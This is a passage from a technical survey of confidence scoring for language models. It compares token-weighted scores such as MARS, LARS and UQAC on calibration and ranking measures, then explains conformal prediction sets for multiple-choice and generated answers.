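| Mean token probability | 0.424 | 0.727 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.393 | 0.738 |
| UQAC | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| UQAC's tokens, each with the solution's mean probability | 0.236 | 0.667 |
| Divergent-token count | 0.130 | 0.753 |
| Divergent-token count with mean probability | 0.132 | 0.808 |
| Trained step grader | 0.181 | 0.904 |

The step grader is a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps. It ranks solutions far better than any other score but has a higher ECE than the divergent-token methods.

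The averages don't show that the count did worse on one set of problems. Its AUROC was higher than that of the mean token probability on MATH-500 (0.819 against 0.672) but lower on AIME 2025 (0.718 against 0.800). One likely reason is that the count's score reaches its floor of 0.05 at ten divergent tokens. Solutions to hard problems may often exceed ten, and they then all get the same score. The version that includes the mean probability has no floor, and its average AUROC was higher than that of the mean probability alone on all four sets of problems.

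Part of the count's success may also come from length, because a longer solution gives two models more places to disagree. In the competition results, each problem contributed 64 solutions, so a score could rank solutions well by reflecting how easy each problem was, even if it didn't distinguish right from wrong solutions to the same problem.

The count can also work when a provider does not return log-probabilities. Li, Liu and colleagues ran two small Qwen models on solutions written by DeepSeek-V3.2 and counted where the Qwen models disagreed. ECE was between 0.094 and 0.127 on four competitions. This method requires only the text, including the written reasoning.

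### What equal numbers of right and wrong answers do to ECE

The ECE figures for both UQAC and the divergent-token count come from artificially balanced sets. Li, Liu and colleagues discarded solutions without a recognisable final answer, then sampled equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, up to 500 of each, so every set was 50% right regardless of the model's accuracy. They repeated the sampling five times and averaged the results.

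This explains an odd pattern in their results. Across the 32 combinations, the models' accuracy ranges from 9% to 89%, yet the ECE of mean token probability stays between 0.37 and 0.45. The mean is above 0.85 for nearly every solution, and the error is roughly its distance from 0.50. With the original proportions of right and wrong solutions, the picture would be very different:

| Model and problems | Accuracy | ECE of mean token probability, balanced set | Approximate ECE with original proportions |
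|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, MATH-500 | 0.892 | 0.445 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME 2025 | 0.091 | 0.444 | 0.85 |

The last column is based on the assumption that right and wrong solutions have about the same mean token probability. This column shows why these figures cannot be compared with those of Ma and colleagues, who kept the natural share of errors.

Balancing also favours scores that are spread around 0.50. A constant confidence of 0.50 would have an ECE of 0 on each of these sets. The divergent-token count's low ECE is more meaningful because the count also ranks solutions well, and balancing does not change AUROC except by chance. But its confidence values would not stay calibrated in ordinary use. If a score of 0.50 were perfectly calibrated on the balanced sets, then with the original proportions about 89% of the solutions with that score would be right for Gemma 3 27B on MATH-500,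 but only about 9% for Qwen2.5 7B on AIME 2025. Before using the count as a probability, a team would have to refit the formula on a sample of solutions with the usual share of errors.

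## Independent tests of token weighting

Most of the gains reported in the last two sections come from experiments by the methods' designers. Outside tests are fewer and cover the methods unevenly. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared MARS with plain sequence probability and perplexity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) tested LARS on questions about images. Neither study tested TokenSAR on its own. The outside evidence on TokenSAR comes from designers of rival methods. TokenSAR clearly beat equal weights in the tests by Yaldiz and colleagues, but only barely in those by Lin, Trivedi and Sun.

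*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* covers MARS and LARS, but its first two authors also led the papers that introduced those methods. It is still useful because it tests whether a threshold chosen on one set of questions works on another. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unweighted scores depend on the type of question, but it doesn't test any weighted scores.

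### MARS against the plain scores

Ou and colleagues used four small open models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with unit tests. Each model answered once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Questions | AUROC, sequence probability | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, MARS | ECE, sequence probability | ECE, perplexity | ECE, MARS |
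|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, direct | 0.684 | 0.691 | 0.688 | 0.387 | 0.591 | 0.473 |
| GSM8K, direct | 0.572 | 0.510 | 0.502 | 0.290 | 0.802 | 0.693 |
| HumanEval, direct | 0.513 | 0.538 | 0.556 | 0.314 | 0.374 | 0.353 |
| TriviaQA, with reasoning | 0.654 | 0.636 | 0.625 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 0.667 | 0.599 | 0.622 | 0.458 | 0.307 | 0.320 |
| HumanEval, with reasoning | 0.540 | 0.486 | 0.543 | 0.481 | 0.259 | 0.229 |

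MARS ranked answers better than perplexity in 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question set and answer style, but better than plain sequence probability in only five. For TriviaQA questions answered directly, the kind for which *MARS* reported its largest gain (4.9 points), the three methods' averages are within 0.007 of each other.

The clearest gains over perplexity are on programs and on mathematics with reasoning. The HumanEval gains are uncertain because each model's AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.05 and most of the values are close to chance. On GSM8K, sequence probability beat MARS for every model in both answer styles. When the models wrote out their reasoning, length probably helped sequence probability, because wrong solutions tend to be longer. MARS weights sum to 1, which removes most of that effect.

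Ou and colleagues also tested CoT-UQ, which weights keywords in the reasoning. Its three white-box versions averaged between 0.49 and 0.52 on TriviaQA and GSM8K, which is chance level, while perplexity reached 0.64 and 0.60. Zhang and Zhang had reported 0.646 for Llama 3.1 8B on other questions. Models this small may be bad at naming and rating their own keywords. Ou and colleagues suspect that the method is also sensitive to answer format and implementation details.

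Their results include a third category, "coverage", which is the area under the risk–coverage curve. It does not measure whether a prediction set contains a right answer. On the curve, "coverage" means the share of questions the system answers. The area is the average of the error rates among the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on. If four answers, sorted from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and their average is 0.146.

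For a given set of marked answers, this number depends only on their order. This number and the area under the accuracy–rejection curve, one of the study's ranking measures, add up to almost exactly 1, so the coverage results repeat the ranking results. On direct TriviaQA answers, this number was 0.543 for MARS and 0.541 for perplexity, where lower is better.

### LARS on new questions and new models

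Binz and colleagues asked two models that read images, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 4B, questions such as where the bird in a picture is commonly found. Each model also received a passage retrieved from Wikipedia. The two models, two question sets and three retrieval methods gave 12 settings. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly, and about 14% did.

The study has no results for TokenSAR, MARS, sequence probability or perplexity. Its main probability baseline, predictive entropy over ten sampled answers, averaged an AUROC of 0.752. LARS with its published weights needs only one answer per question. It averaged 0.730 and beat predictive entropy in five of the 12 settings. Binz and colleagues then retrained LARS on up to five answers to each of 15,000 questions.

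| Version of LARS | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Published weights | 0.730 |
| Retrained on the same question set and model | 0.843 |
| Retrained on answers from the other model | 0.778 |
| Retrained on the other question set | 0.709 |

Retraining on the wrong kind of question gave worse results than not retraining. Changing the model did less harm, as Yaldiz and colleagues had found with text-only questions. It therefore matters more that the labelled answers come from the right kind of question than from the right model.

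Exact matching may exaggerate the gain from retraining. LARS takes the answer's text as input, so it can learn which forms of answer an exact match accepts, such as a bare name instead of a sentence. Learning this would give it a high AUROC without making it any better at detecting factual errors.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a threshold, but AUROC is calculated without one. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* tested thresholds with Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, using GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. The researchers chose each threshold on 500 labelled questions to catch a target share of the wrong answers, then applied it to 1,000 other questions. If the target is 80% and the threshold catches 70% of the wrong answers, the error is 0.10. The table gives the average error over all targets from 0 to 100%, with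 TriviaQA as the test set.

| Model | Threshold chosen on | Length-normalised probability | MARS | SAR | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.030 | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 0.093 | 0.025 | 0.059 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 0.103 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TriviaQA | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.048 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Natural Questions | 0.035 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
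| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 0.049 | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.289 |

Perplexity would make the same errors as length-normalised probability. All four scores did well when the threshold came from the same question set. MARS was the most stable when the threshold came from a different set, although the evidence comes from a team that includes the designers of MARS.

LARS was the least stable. With GPT-4o-mini and a threshold chosen on TriviaQA, its error on GSM8K was 0.395, compared with 0.069 for the length-normalised probability, even though its 18,000 training examples included all three question sets. LARS can still score right answers above wrong ones within each set, but answers that score 0.6, for example, may be mostly right in one set and mostly wrong in another.

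Choosing the threshold on the test questions hides this problem completely, because the share of wrong answers caught then matches the target by construction, no matter which score is used.

### When the marking favours short answers

Comparisons between weighted scores and sequence probability are especially sensitive to how the marking treats long answers. Suppose a model gives two one-token answers and two ten-token answers, and one of each pair is right:

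| Answer | Actually right? | Sequence probability | Length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | Yes | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| One token | No | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten tokens | Yes | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Ten tokens | No | 0.08 | 0.78 |

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.75. Suppose an automatic marker rejects the long right answer because its wording differs too much from a short reference, so only the first answer counts as right. The AUROC of the sequence probability then rises to 1.00 and that of the length-normalised probability falls to 0.33, although neither the answers nor the scores have changed.

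When a marking method wrongly penalises long answers, sequence probability gains an advantage because it penalises them too, while TokenSAR and MARS are put at a disadvantage. This may have happened in the tests by Duan and colleagues. The risk is greatest with exact matching and measures of word overlap. A language model that judges meaning should be less sensitive to length, and a unit test or a comparison of final numbers doesn't depend on wording. The GSM8K result in favour of sequence probability is therefore hard to explain as a marking error.

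A simple check is to report AUROC separately for short and long answers. If one score's lead disappears within each group, the lead came from length. Length may still be a real sign of difficulty, so people need to grade a sample of long answers to test whether it is.

### Questions with one short answer

Most tests of token weighting use questions with a single short answer, which suit probability scores unusually well. Goloburda and colleagues tested the effect of question type by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any of several, and a third leaves out information needed to answer it. They tested five models, including GPT-4.1, and used GPT-5 to mark the answers.

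Their measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the remaining answers improve as a system rejects the least confident ones. A PRR of 0 means this is no better than rejecting answers at random, and 1 means it is as good as rejecting every wrong answer first.

| Questions | PRR, sequence probability | PRR, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | 0.580 | 0.556 |
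| Several right answers | 0.417 | 0.372 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| All three types | 0.415 | 0.372 |

As in the earlier prime-number example, several right answers share the probability, so each looks doubtful. Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error, overconfidence. The models almost never responded with a clarifying question and instead answered one interpretation with high probability.

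Token weighting could worsen the problem of questions with several right answers. Suppose a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, and the model writes "One example is camels" with token probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.10. The last probability is low only because nine other animals would be equally good answers. With equal weights, the score is 0.55. With weights of 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.80, it falls to 0.16. The largest weight is correctly on the word that answers the question, but that word's probability reflects the number of good choices, not the chance of an error. Goloburda and colleagues did not include a weighted score, so their data don't measure the size of this effect in practice.

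The methods also do worse on longer answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* split biographies and other long texts into separate claims and scored each one, and PRR was noticeably lower than on TriviaQA. The best approach was to turn each claim into a question, have the model answer it and score the new answer. Scoring the claim as a response to the user's original request worked worst.

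In the same study, typing errors and earlier conversation in the prompt had little effect on most methods, but an instruction to sound confident weakened many of them. Scores based on token probabilities weakened most with GPT-4o-mini. A company that tells its assistant to avoid hesitation might therefore make the confidence scores it needs to catch mistakes less reliable.

### Why better weights need not improve calibration

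TokenSAR, MARS and similar scores are weighted geometric means of token probabilities. The formula doesn't account for how often answers are right, and because the weights add up to 1, the score can't fall below the lowest token probability. Suppose every token in a group of answers has a probability of at least 0.90, but only 60% of the answers are right. Every answer then scores at least 0.90 whatever the weights, so the average confidence is at least 0.30 above the accuracy and ECE is at least 0.30.

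Making the weights add up to 1 is only a convention that keeps scores comparable across lengths. Doubling every weight would square every score, so 0.90 would become 0.81. The ranking would stay the same, but ECE could rise or fall.

The results of Ou and colleagues show that a score can be better calibrated than another but worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. For Llama 3.2 3B on direct TriviaQA answers, MARS had the lowest AUROC of the three scores, 0.584, but also the lowest ECE, 0.253. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.606 and an ECE of 0.379.

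Sequence probability is an even more extreme example. On GSM8K, its ECE was 0.036 for Llama 3.2 1B answering directly and 0.824 for Qwen3 4B with reasoning, although its AUROC was similar, at 0.621 and 0.664. In both cases the Brier score almost equals the ECE, as happens when nearly every score is close to 0, because both measures then equal the share of right answers. The small model therefore looked much better calibrated only because it was nearly always wrong, while the larger one was usually right.

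A similar effect may explain why MARS had a lower ECE than perplexity in 16 of the 24 combinations. MARS puts extra weight on the words that state the answer. These often have lower probabilities than the words around them, so MARS scores tend to be lower, which reduces ECE when a model is overconfident. On direct TriviaQA and GSM8K answers, where no model got much more than half of the questions right, MARS had the lower ECE in all eight cases. For Qwen3 4B on GSM8K with reasoning, where the model was right about 83% of the time, MARS had an ECE of 0.115 and perplexity had 0.057. The constant-replacement test in the previous section gave reason to suspect something similar of UQAC. Perplexity also has no upper limit, so its ECE depends partly on how a study converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

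Turning a weighted score into a probability requires fitting a map, such as Platt scaling or isotonic regression, to labelled answers. Better weights can still help after this step, even if ECE stays the same. Suppose half of a model's answers are right. If the score is useless, the best the map can do is assign 0.5 to every answer, which gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. If a better score divides the answers into two equal groups, one 90% right and the other 10% right, the map can assign 0.9 and 0.1. ECE is again 0, but the Brier score drops to 0.09. A fair comparison therefore requires fitting the same kind of map to every score on separate data, as Hoche and colleagues did, and reporting the Brier score alongside ECE.

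### Where weighting is worth the cost

A one-token answer has the same score under any weights that add up to 1, so weighting can help only when an answer contains words that don't state the fact. This may be one reason MARS and perplexity were so close on direct TriviaQA answers. Teams can expect little benefit from token weighting if their model gives only names and dates, and more if it answers in full sentences.

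A trained scorer works better if labelled answers to the right kind of question are available. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, the best of 19 methods had a PRR of 0.78 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA and 0.72 on GSM8K. Two of the methods, LARS and a classifier applied to hidden states, were trained on labelled answers. The best results among the other 17 were 0.68 and 0.59.

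Combining scores needs fewer labels. The same study used 100 questions to put all 19 scores on a common scale, then took their plain average. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, the average had a PRR of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, it reached only 0.62, well below the best single method. A linear combination fitted to the 100 labelled answers did better there, with a PRR of 0.73, or 0.75 if each score was first calibrated with isotonic regression.

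As in the designers' own tests, comparing several sampled answers usually improved ranking more than reweighting the tokens of one. Ou and colleagues got some of their best results from EigV, which uses only the text of sampled answers to estimate how many different meanings they contain. On TriviaQA, its average AUROC was 0.777 for direct answers and 0.848 with reasoning, compared with 0.688 and 0.625 for MARS. But for Qwen3 4B answering TriviaQA directly, plain sequence probability reached 0.847 and EigV only 0.757. On HumanEval with reasoning, EigV barely beat MARS, averaging 0.549 to 0.543, perhaps because two correct programs can look very different.

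## Conformal prediction when the possible answers can be listed

Conformal prediction uses labelled answers to set a threshold, and the system returns a prediction set containing every candidate answer that passes. The method guarantees a chosen level of coverage, which is how often the prediction set includes the correct answer. Platt scaling and isotonic regression offer no guarantee about new answers. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case for conformal prediction because the system can test every possible answer.

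Researchers usually get a probability for each option by showing the model the question with its lettered options, reading the next-token logits of the letters and applying the softmax to those alone. This takes one pass and no text generation. The probabilities can depend on which letters are counted. Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested Jais-7B, a model adapted for Arabic that often answered Arabic questions with Arabic letters. Latin letters received only 48% of its next-token probability. Also counting the Arabic letters raised the total to 93% and changed the model's top choice on 35% of the questions, though its accuracy stayed about the same.

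### Setting the threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration questions separate from the model's training data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the procedure, which for multiple-choice questions works as follows:

1. Collect $n$ calibration questions with known answers.
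2. For each one, calculate the nonconformity score $s_i = 1 - p(\text{right option})$. A high score means that the model gave the right option a low probability.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number. The threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest score.
4. For a new question, keep every option $y$ with $1 - p(y) \le q$.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the error rate is 10%. Then $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If the two largest scores are 0.85 and 0.93, the threshold is 0.85, and the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A new question whose options have probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set containing the first two. If the probabilities were 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the set would have one option,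 and if they were 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20, it would have all four.

### Why the guarantee holds

The theorem requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, a condition that real use can break. If they are, then

$$P(\text{the set contains the right option}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If no two scores can be equal, the probability is also at most $1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$, so the sets don't contain the correct answer much more often than required.

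The proof depends only on the order of 20 scores: the 19 calibration scores and the score of the new question's right option, which is unknown. Exchangeability means that every ordering of these scores is equally likely, so the new score has a 1 in 20 chance of being the smallest, the same chance of being the second smallest, and so on.

The set contains the right option exactly when that option's score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. Without ties, this means its score is among the 18 smallest of the 20 scores, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, the probability is $k/(n+1)$, and the rounding in step 3 makes this at least $1 - \alpha$. Ties can only raise coverage, because the system keeps options whose score equals the threshold.

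The proof also shows why the formula uses $n + 1$ instead of $n$. With ten calibration questions and a 10% error rate, the formula gives $k = 10$, and the tenth smallest score gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%. Using $n$ would give the ninth smallest score, with coverage of only 9/11, or 82%. With eight questions, $k$ would be 9, but there are only eight scores, so the system has to keep every option. A 10% error rate therefore requires at least nine calibration questions.

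The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate or calibrated, though they affect which options end up in the set.

### Coverage with one particular calibration set

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have drawn. A team usually draws one set and keeps the threshold computed from it, so its actual coverage may be higher or lower than 90%.

Let $F(q)$ be the share of all future questions whose right option has a score of at most $q$, which is the coverage for threshold $q$. If the questions are independent draws from the same source and the scores are continuous, applying $F$ to each calibration score gives a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The coverage is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, which follows a known distribution:

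$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

Angelopoulos and Bates credit this result to Vladimir Vovk, who published it in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The distribution's mean is $k/(n+1)$, as in the theorem. With a target of 90%, the spread depends on the number of calibration questions as follows.

| Calibration questions | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
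|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 0.07 | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.03 | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.01 | Less than 0.01% |

With 19 calibration questions, about 8% of calibration sets would give coverage below 80%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 for most purposes, which typically puts coverage between 88% and 92%.

A team that wants to be more certain of reaching 90% coverage can choose a stricter threshold. With 29 calibration questions and the largest score as the threshold, coverage falls below 90% only if all 29 scores lie in the lowest 90% of the distribution. The chance of that is $0.9^{29}$, or just under 5%. The prediction sets also get larger, since average coverage rises to 29/30, or about 97%.

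A small test set adds more noise. With 999 calibration questions and 100 test questions, the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates gives the measured coverage a standard deviation of 0.03, so a result of 0.86 would not indicate a programming error. Mariya's results show both effects. Average coverage over 100 random splits was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. But for Qwen2.5-7B on English questions, with a target of 0.90 and 704 calibration questions, coverage on a single split had a 95% range of 0.860 to 0.935, estimated by resampling.

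### What happens with a useless score

A program that ignores the question can still reach high coverage with large sets, and conformal prediction automatically makes the sets large enough. If the program gives each option a random score between 0 and 1, the threshold for a 10% error rate will be close to 0.9, and the average set will have 3.6 of four options. If the program gives every option the same score, that score becomes the threshold and every set contains all four options.

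At 90% coverage, a score is therefore informative only to the extent that its sets have fewer than 3.6 options on average.

### The adaptive score

The score $1 - p$, often called LAC, comes from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). When the model's probabilities are accurate, it gives the smallest prediction sets on average for a given coverage. But Romano, Sesia and Candès point out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) that it applies the same probability threshold to easy and hard questions, so the errors can be concentrated among the hard ones.

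Suppose the probabilities are accurate and the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For an easy question with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it keeps one option, which is right 97% of the time. For a hard question with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.13 and 0.12, it keeps two options, which include the right answer only 75% of the time.

Their alternative, adaptive prediction sets (APS), scores an option by adding up the probabilities of all options that are at least as likely:

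$$s(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, p(y') \ge p(y)} p(y')$$

The options of the hard question then score 0.40, 0.75, 0.88 and 1.00. With a threshold of 0.90, the set contains three options and includes the correct one 88% of the time, much closer to the target. But for the easy question, even the most likely option scores 0.97, so the set is empty.

Romano and colleagues solve this by randomising. The system includes the option that crosses the threshold just often enough to bring coverage to 90% on each question. For the easy question, it keeps the most likely option 93% of the time, and for the hard one, it adds the fourth option one time in six. Randomly returning an empty set for an easy question is awkward, so many implementations skip the randomisation and always keep at least the most likely option, which pushes coverage above the target.

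Without randomisation, APS has another drawback for confident models. If a model assigns probability 0.99 to the right option on most questions, those options also score 0.99, and the threshold is close to 1. With a threshold of 0.99, a question whose options have probabilities 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 gets a set of three options, whereas the simple score gave two in the earlier example.

### The first tests on language models

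In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the simple score to LLaMA-13B on 16 MMLU subjects. They averaged the option probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different example question. They split each subject's questions equally between calibration and testing, and repeated the split 100 times.

At a 90% target, the average set size ranged from 2.4 options in marketing to 3.7 in formal logic. The formal logic sets were about as large as randomly chosen sets would need to be to reach the same target. Lowering the target to 80% reduced the sizes to 1.6 and 3.2. In every subject, the model's top answer was right more often when the set was small.

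*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) made a much larger comparison, with 10,000 questions for each of five tasks: general knowledge, reading comprehension, commonsense inference, choosing a reply in a dialogue and choosing a summary. Half of the questions were for calibration. Each question had six options, but two, "I don't know" and "None of the above", were never right. The table shows averages over the five tasks, at a target coverage of 0.90, for five of the 11 models in the main comparison.

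| Model | Accuracy | Coverage, simple score | Coverage, APS | Set size, simple score | Set size, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 0.740 | 0.907 | 0.952 | 1.64 | 2.70 |
| Yi-6B | 0.690 | 0.902 | 0.940 | 1.98 | 2.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.641 | 0.902 | 0.934 | 2.14 | 2.71 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.465 | 0.901 | 0.909 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.248 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 3.75 | 3.74 |

Falcon-7B did no better than guessing among the four real options, and its sets were slightly larger than the 3.6 options that random selection would give. It still met the coverage target.

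APS gave the more accurate models much larger sets and more coverage than necessary. Ye and colleagues used the version without randomisation and filled empty sets with the most likely option, and these two choices probably explain most of the excess.

The simple score has the opposite problem when a model is more accurate than the target. On reading comprehension, Qwen-14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, and the average set size was 1.00. The sets were just the model's answers, so their size did not distinguish doubtful questions from easy ones. A team using a model this accurate would need a higher target, such as 99%, to get useful sets.

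### Why models of equal accuracy can need different set sizes

Accuracy depends only on a model's first choice. Set size also depends on how much probability the right option gets when the first choice is wrong. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions, where both give the right option 0.80 and the others 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. They differ on the other 30%:

| | Probabilities on the hard questions | Options kept | Set size, easy questions | Set size, hard questions | Average set size |
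|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50, **0.40**, 0.05, 0.05 | At least 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Model B | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, **0.10** | At least 0.10 | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |

The right option is in bold. To reach 90% coverage, the threshold must include the right option on some of the hard questions. Because the hard questions are all alike, it then includes the right option on all of them. Model A's second choice is always right when its first is wrong, so someone checking its sets has half as many options to consider.

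Ye and colleagues report a similar pair of models. On reading comprehension, Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 65.8% and DeepSeek-7B had 65.4%. With the simple score, the average set size was 2.20 for Llama-2-7B and 2.50 for DeepSeek-7B, although DeepSeek-7B's coverage was slightly lower.

They also claim, more strongly, that a clearly more accurate model can be less certain, and give four examples based on set sizes averaged over the two scores. With the simple score alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four. For example, Qwen-14B was right on 91% of the commonsense questions and Yi-6B on 77%. Qwen-14B had the larger average set size over the two scores (2.02 against 1.88), but the smaller one with the simple score (1.01 against 1.53). Most of this evidence therefore reflects how APS treats confident models.

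Entropy can't replace set size in such comparisons, because it doesn't depend on which option is right. Ye and colleagues tested this by converting entropy $H$, in bits, into an equivalent number of options, $2^H$, which is 4 when four options are equally likely. For InternLM-7B, sets of this size had coverage between 83% and 96% depending on the task, compared with 90% to 93% for conformal prediction.

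### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mariya's November 2026 study compared Qwen2.5-7B with Jais-7B on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic medical exam questions. Most questions had four options, but some of the Arabic ones had five or six. The table gives results for the simple score at a 90% target, after temperature scaling.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Coverage | Average share of options in the set | Sets with one option | Sets with every option |
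|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.561 | 0.905 | 63% | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.430 | 0.901 | 78% | 5% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 0.369 | 0.902 | 86% | 1% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 | 0.900 | 89% | 0.2% | 67% |

A random selection would need to include 90% of the options, so Jais's prediction sets on Arabic questions were nearly useless. The two groups of questions cover different subjects and levels, so the differences in results between languages may not be due to language itself.

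Temperature scaling removed 82–93% of the expected calibration error but did not make the sets smaller. For Qwen on English questions, the average set had 2.51 options before and after scaling, and for Jais, the sets became slightly larger. A single temperature changes how confident the model looks overall but adds no information about which option is right.

The 90% guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with a single option, even though such a set looks like a confident answer. Qwen's one-option sets were right 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. Kumar and colleagues had found coverage close to 90% at every set size in most subjects. LLaMA-13B's option probabilities were already fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 1–7%, which may explain the difference. A team that plans to act automatically on one-option sets should measure how often those sets are right.

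The choice of score also affects how many sets contain only one option. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with 5,000 calibration questions. RAPS, a version of APS that penalises large sets, had 95% coverage and averaged 2.60 options per set, and 78% of its sets had more than one option. A score designed to produce single answers had the same coverage and averaged 2.63 options, but only 54% of its sets had more than one. A user who wants a single answer as often as possible would prefer the second score.

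Larger sets can still be useful. *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) removes the excluded options from the question and asks the model again. If the set is {C, D}, the model then chooses between only two answers. The final accuracy can't exceed the coverage of the sets, because the model can't choose a correct option that the first step removed.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra et al., 2026) tested open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two medical question datasets. For most models, larger prediction sets went with lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 was an exception in some settings, where adding an option to abstain increased both its accuracy and its set size. An extra option can make sets larger because there is one more answer to include. When Qwen models reasoned before answering, the sets built with the simple score were only slightly smaller.

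Machcha and colleagues could not test OpenAI's reasoning models, which did not return log-probabilities. Sampled answers can be used instead, because the theorem allows any score. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 each MMLU question 50 times and used each option's share of the answers as its probability, after smoothing to avoid zeros. The prediction sets contained an average of 1.65 of the six options, with 90.4% coverage. Ye and colleagues also checked the approach on Qwen-72B, where the average set size was 2.43 with sampling and 2.33 with the model's own logits. Sampling requires 50 answers per question instead of a single pass.

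## Conformal sets of whole generated texts

For a multiple-choice question, a system can compare every option's score with the conformal threshold. It can't do this for free-form answers because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Many wordings can also state the same answer, so there is no single correct text.

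Methods for free-form text sample a limited number of candidates from the model and build the prediction set from those. An admission function returns 1 for an acceptable text and 0 for any other. Coverage is the share of prompts whose set contains at least one acceptable text.

### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the rules for sampling instead of a cut-off on a fixed list of answers. Their method, CLM, has three thresholds and builds a set for each prompt as follows:

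1. Sample a new text from the model.
2. Discard it if its similarity to a text already in the set is above $\lambda_1$, or if its length-normalised probability is below $\lambda_2$.
3. Otherwise, add it to the set.
4. Calculate a score for the whole set. Stop if the score is at least $\lambda_3$ or if this was the 20th sample. If not, return to step 1.

The simplest set score is the number of samples drawn so far. If every sample had a 40% chance of being acceptable, five samples would all fail only 7.8% of the time ($0.6^5$), so stopping at five would keep the error rate below 10%. But a fixed number draws more samples than easy prompts need. Quach and colleagues also tried the highest length-normalised probability in the set and the sum of these probabilities. Both scores let the system stop early when it finds a likely text.

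In one example, the model writes reports on a chest X-ray, and sampling stops when the sum of the reports' scores reaches 0.000282. The first two reports score 0.0000145 and 0.0000198, so sampling continues. The third scores 0.00536, which takes the sum past the threshold, and the system returns all three reports. Only the third is acceptable. For another X-ray, the sum passes the threshold after five reports, none of which is acceptable.

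These scores are tiny partly because CLM normalises for length less strongly than the geometric mean does. It divides the log-probability of a text of $T$ tokens by $((5+T)/6)^{0.6}$ instead of by $T$, which still puts long texts at a disadvantage. If every token has a probability of 0.82, the geometric mean is 0.82 at any length, but CLM's version is 0.54 for 4 tokens and 0.09 for 40.

### What counts as acceptable

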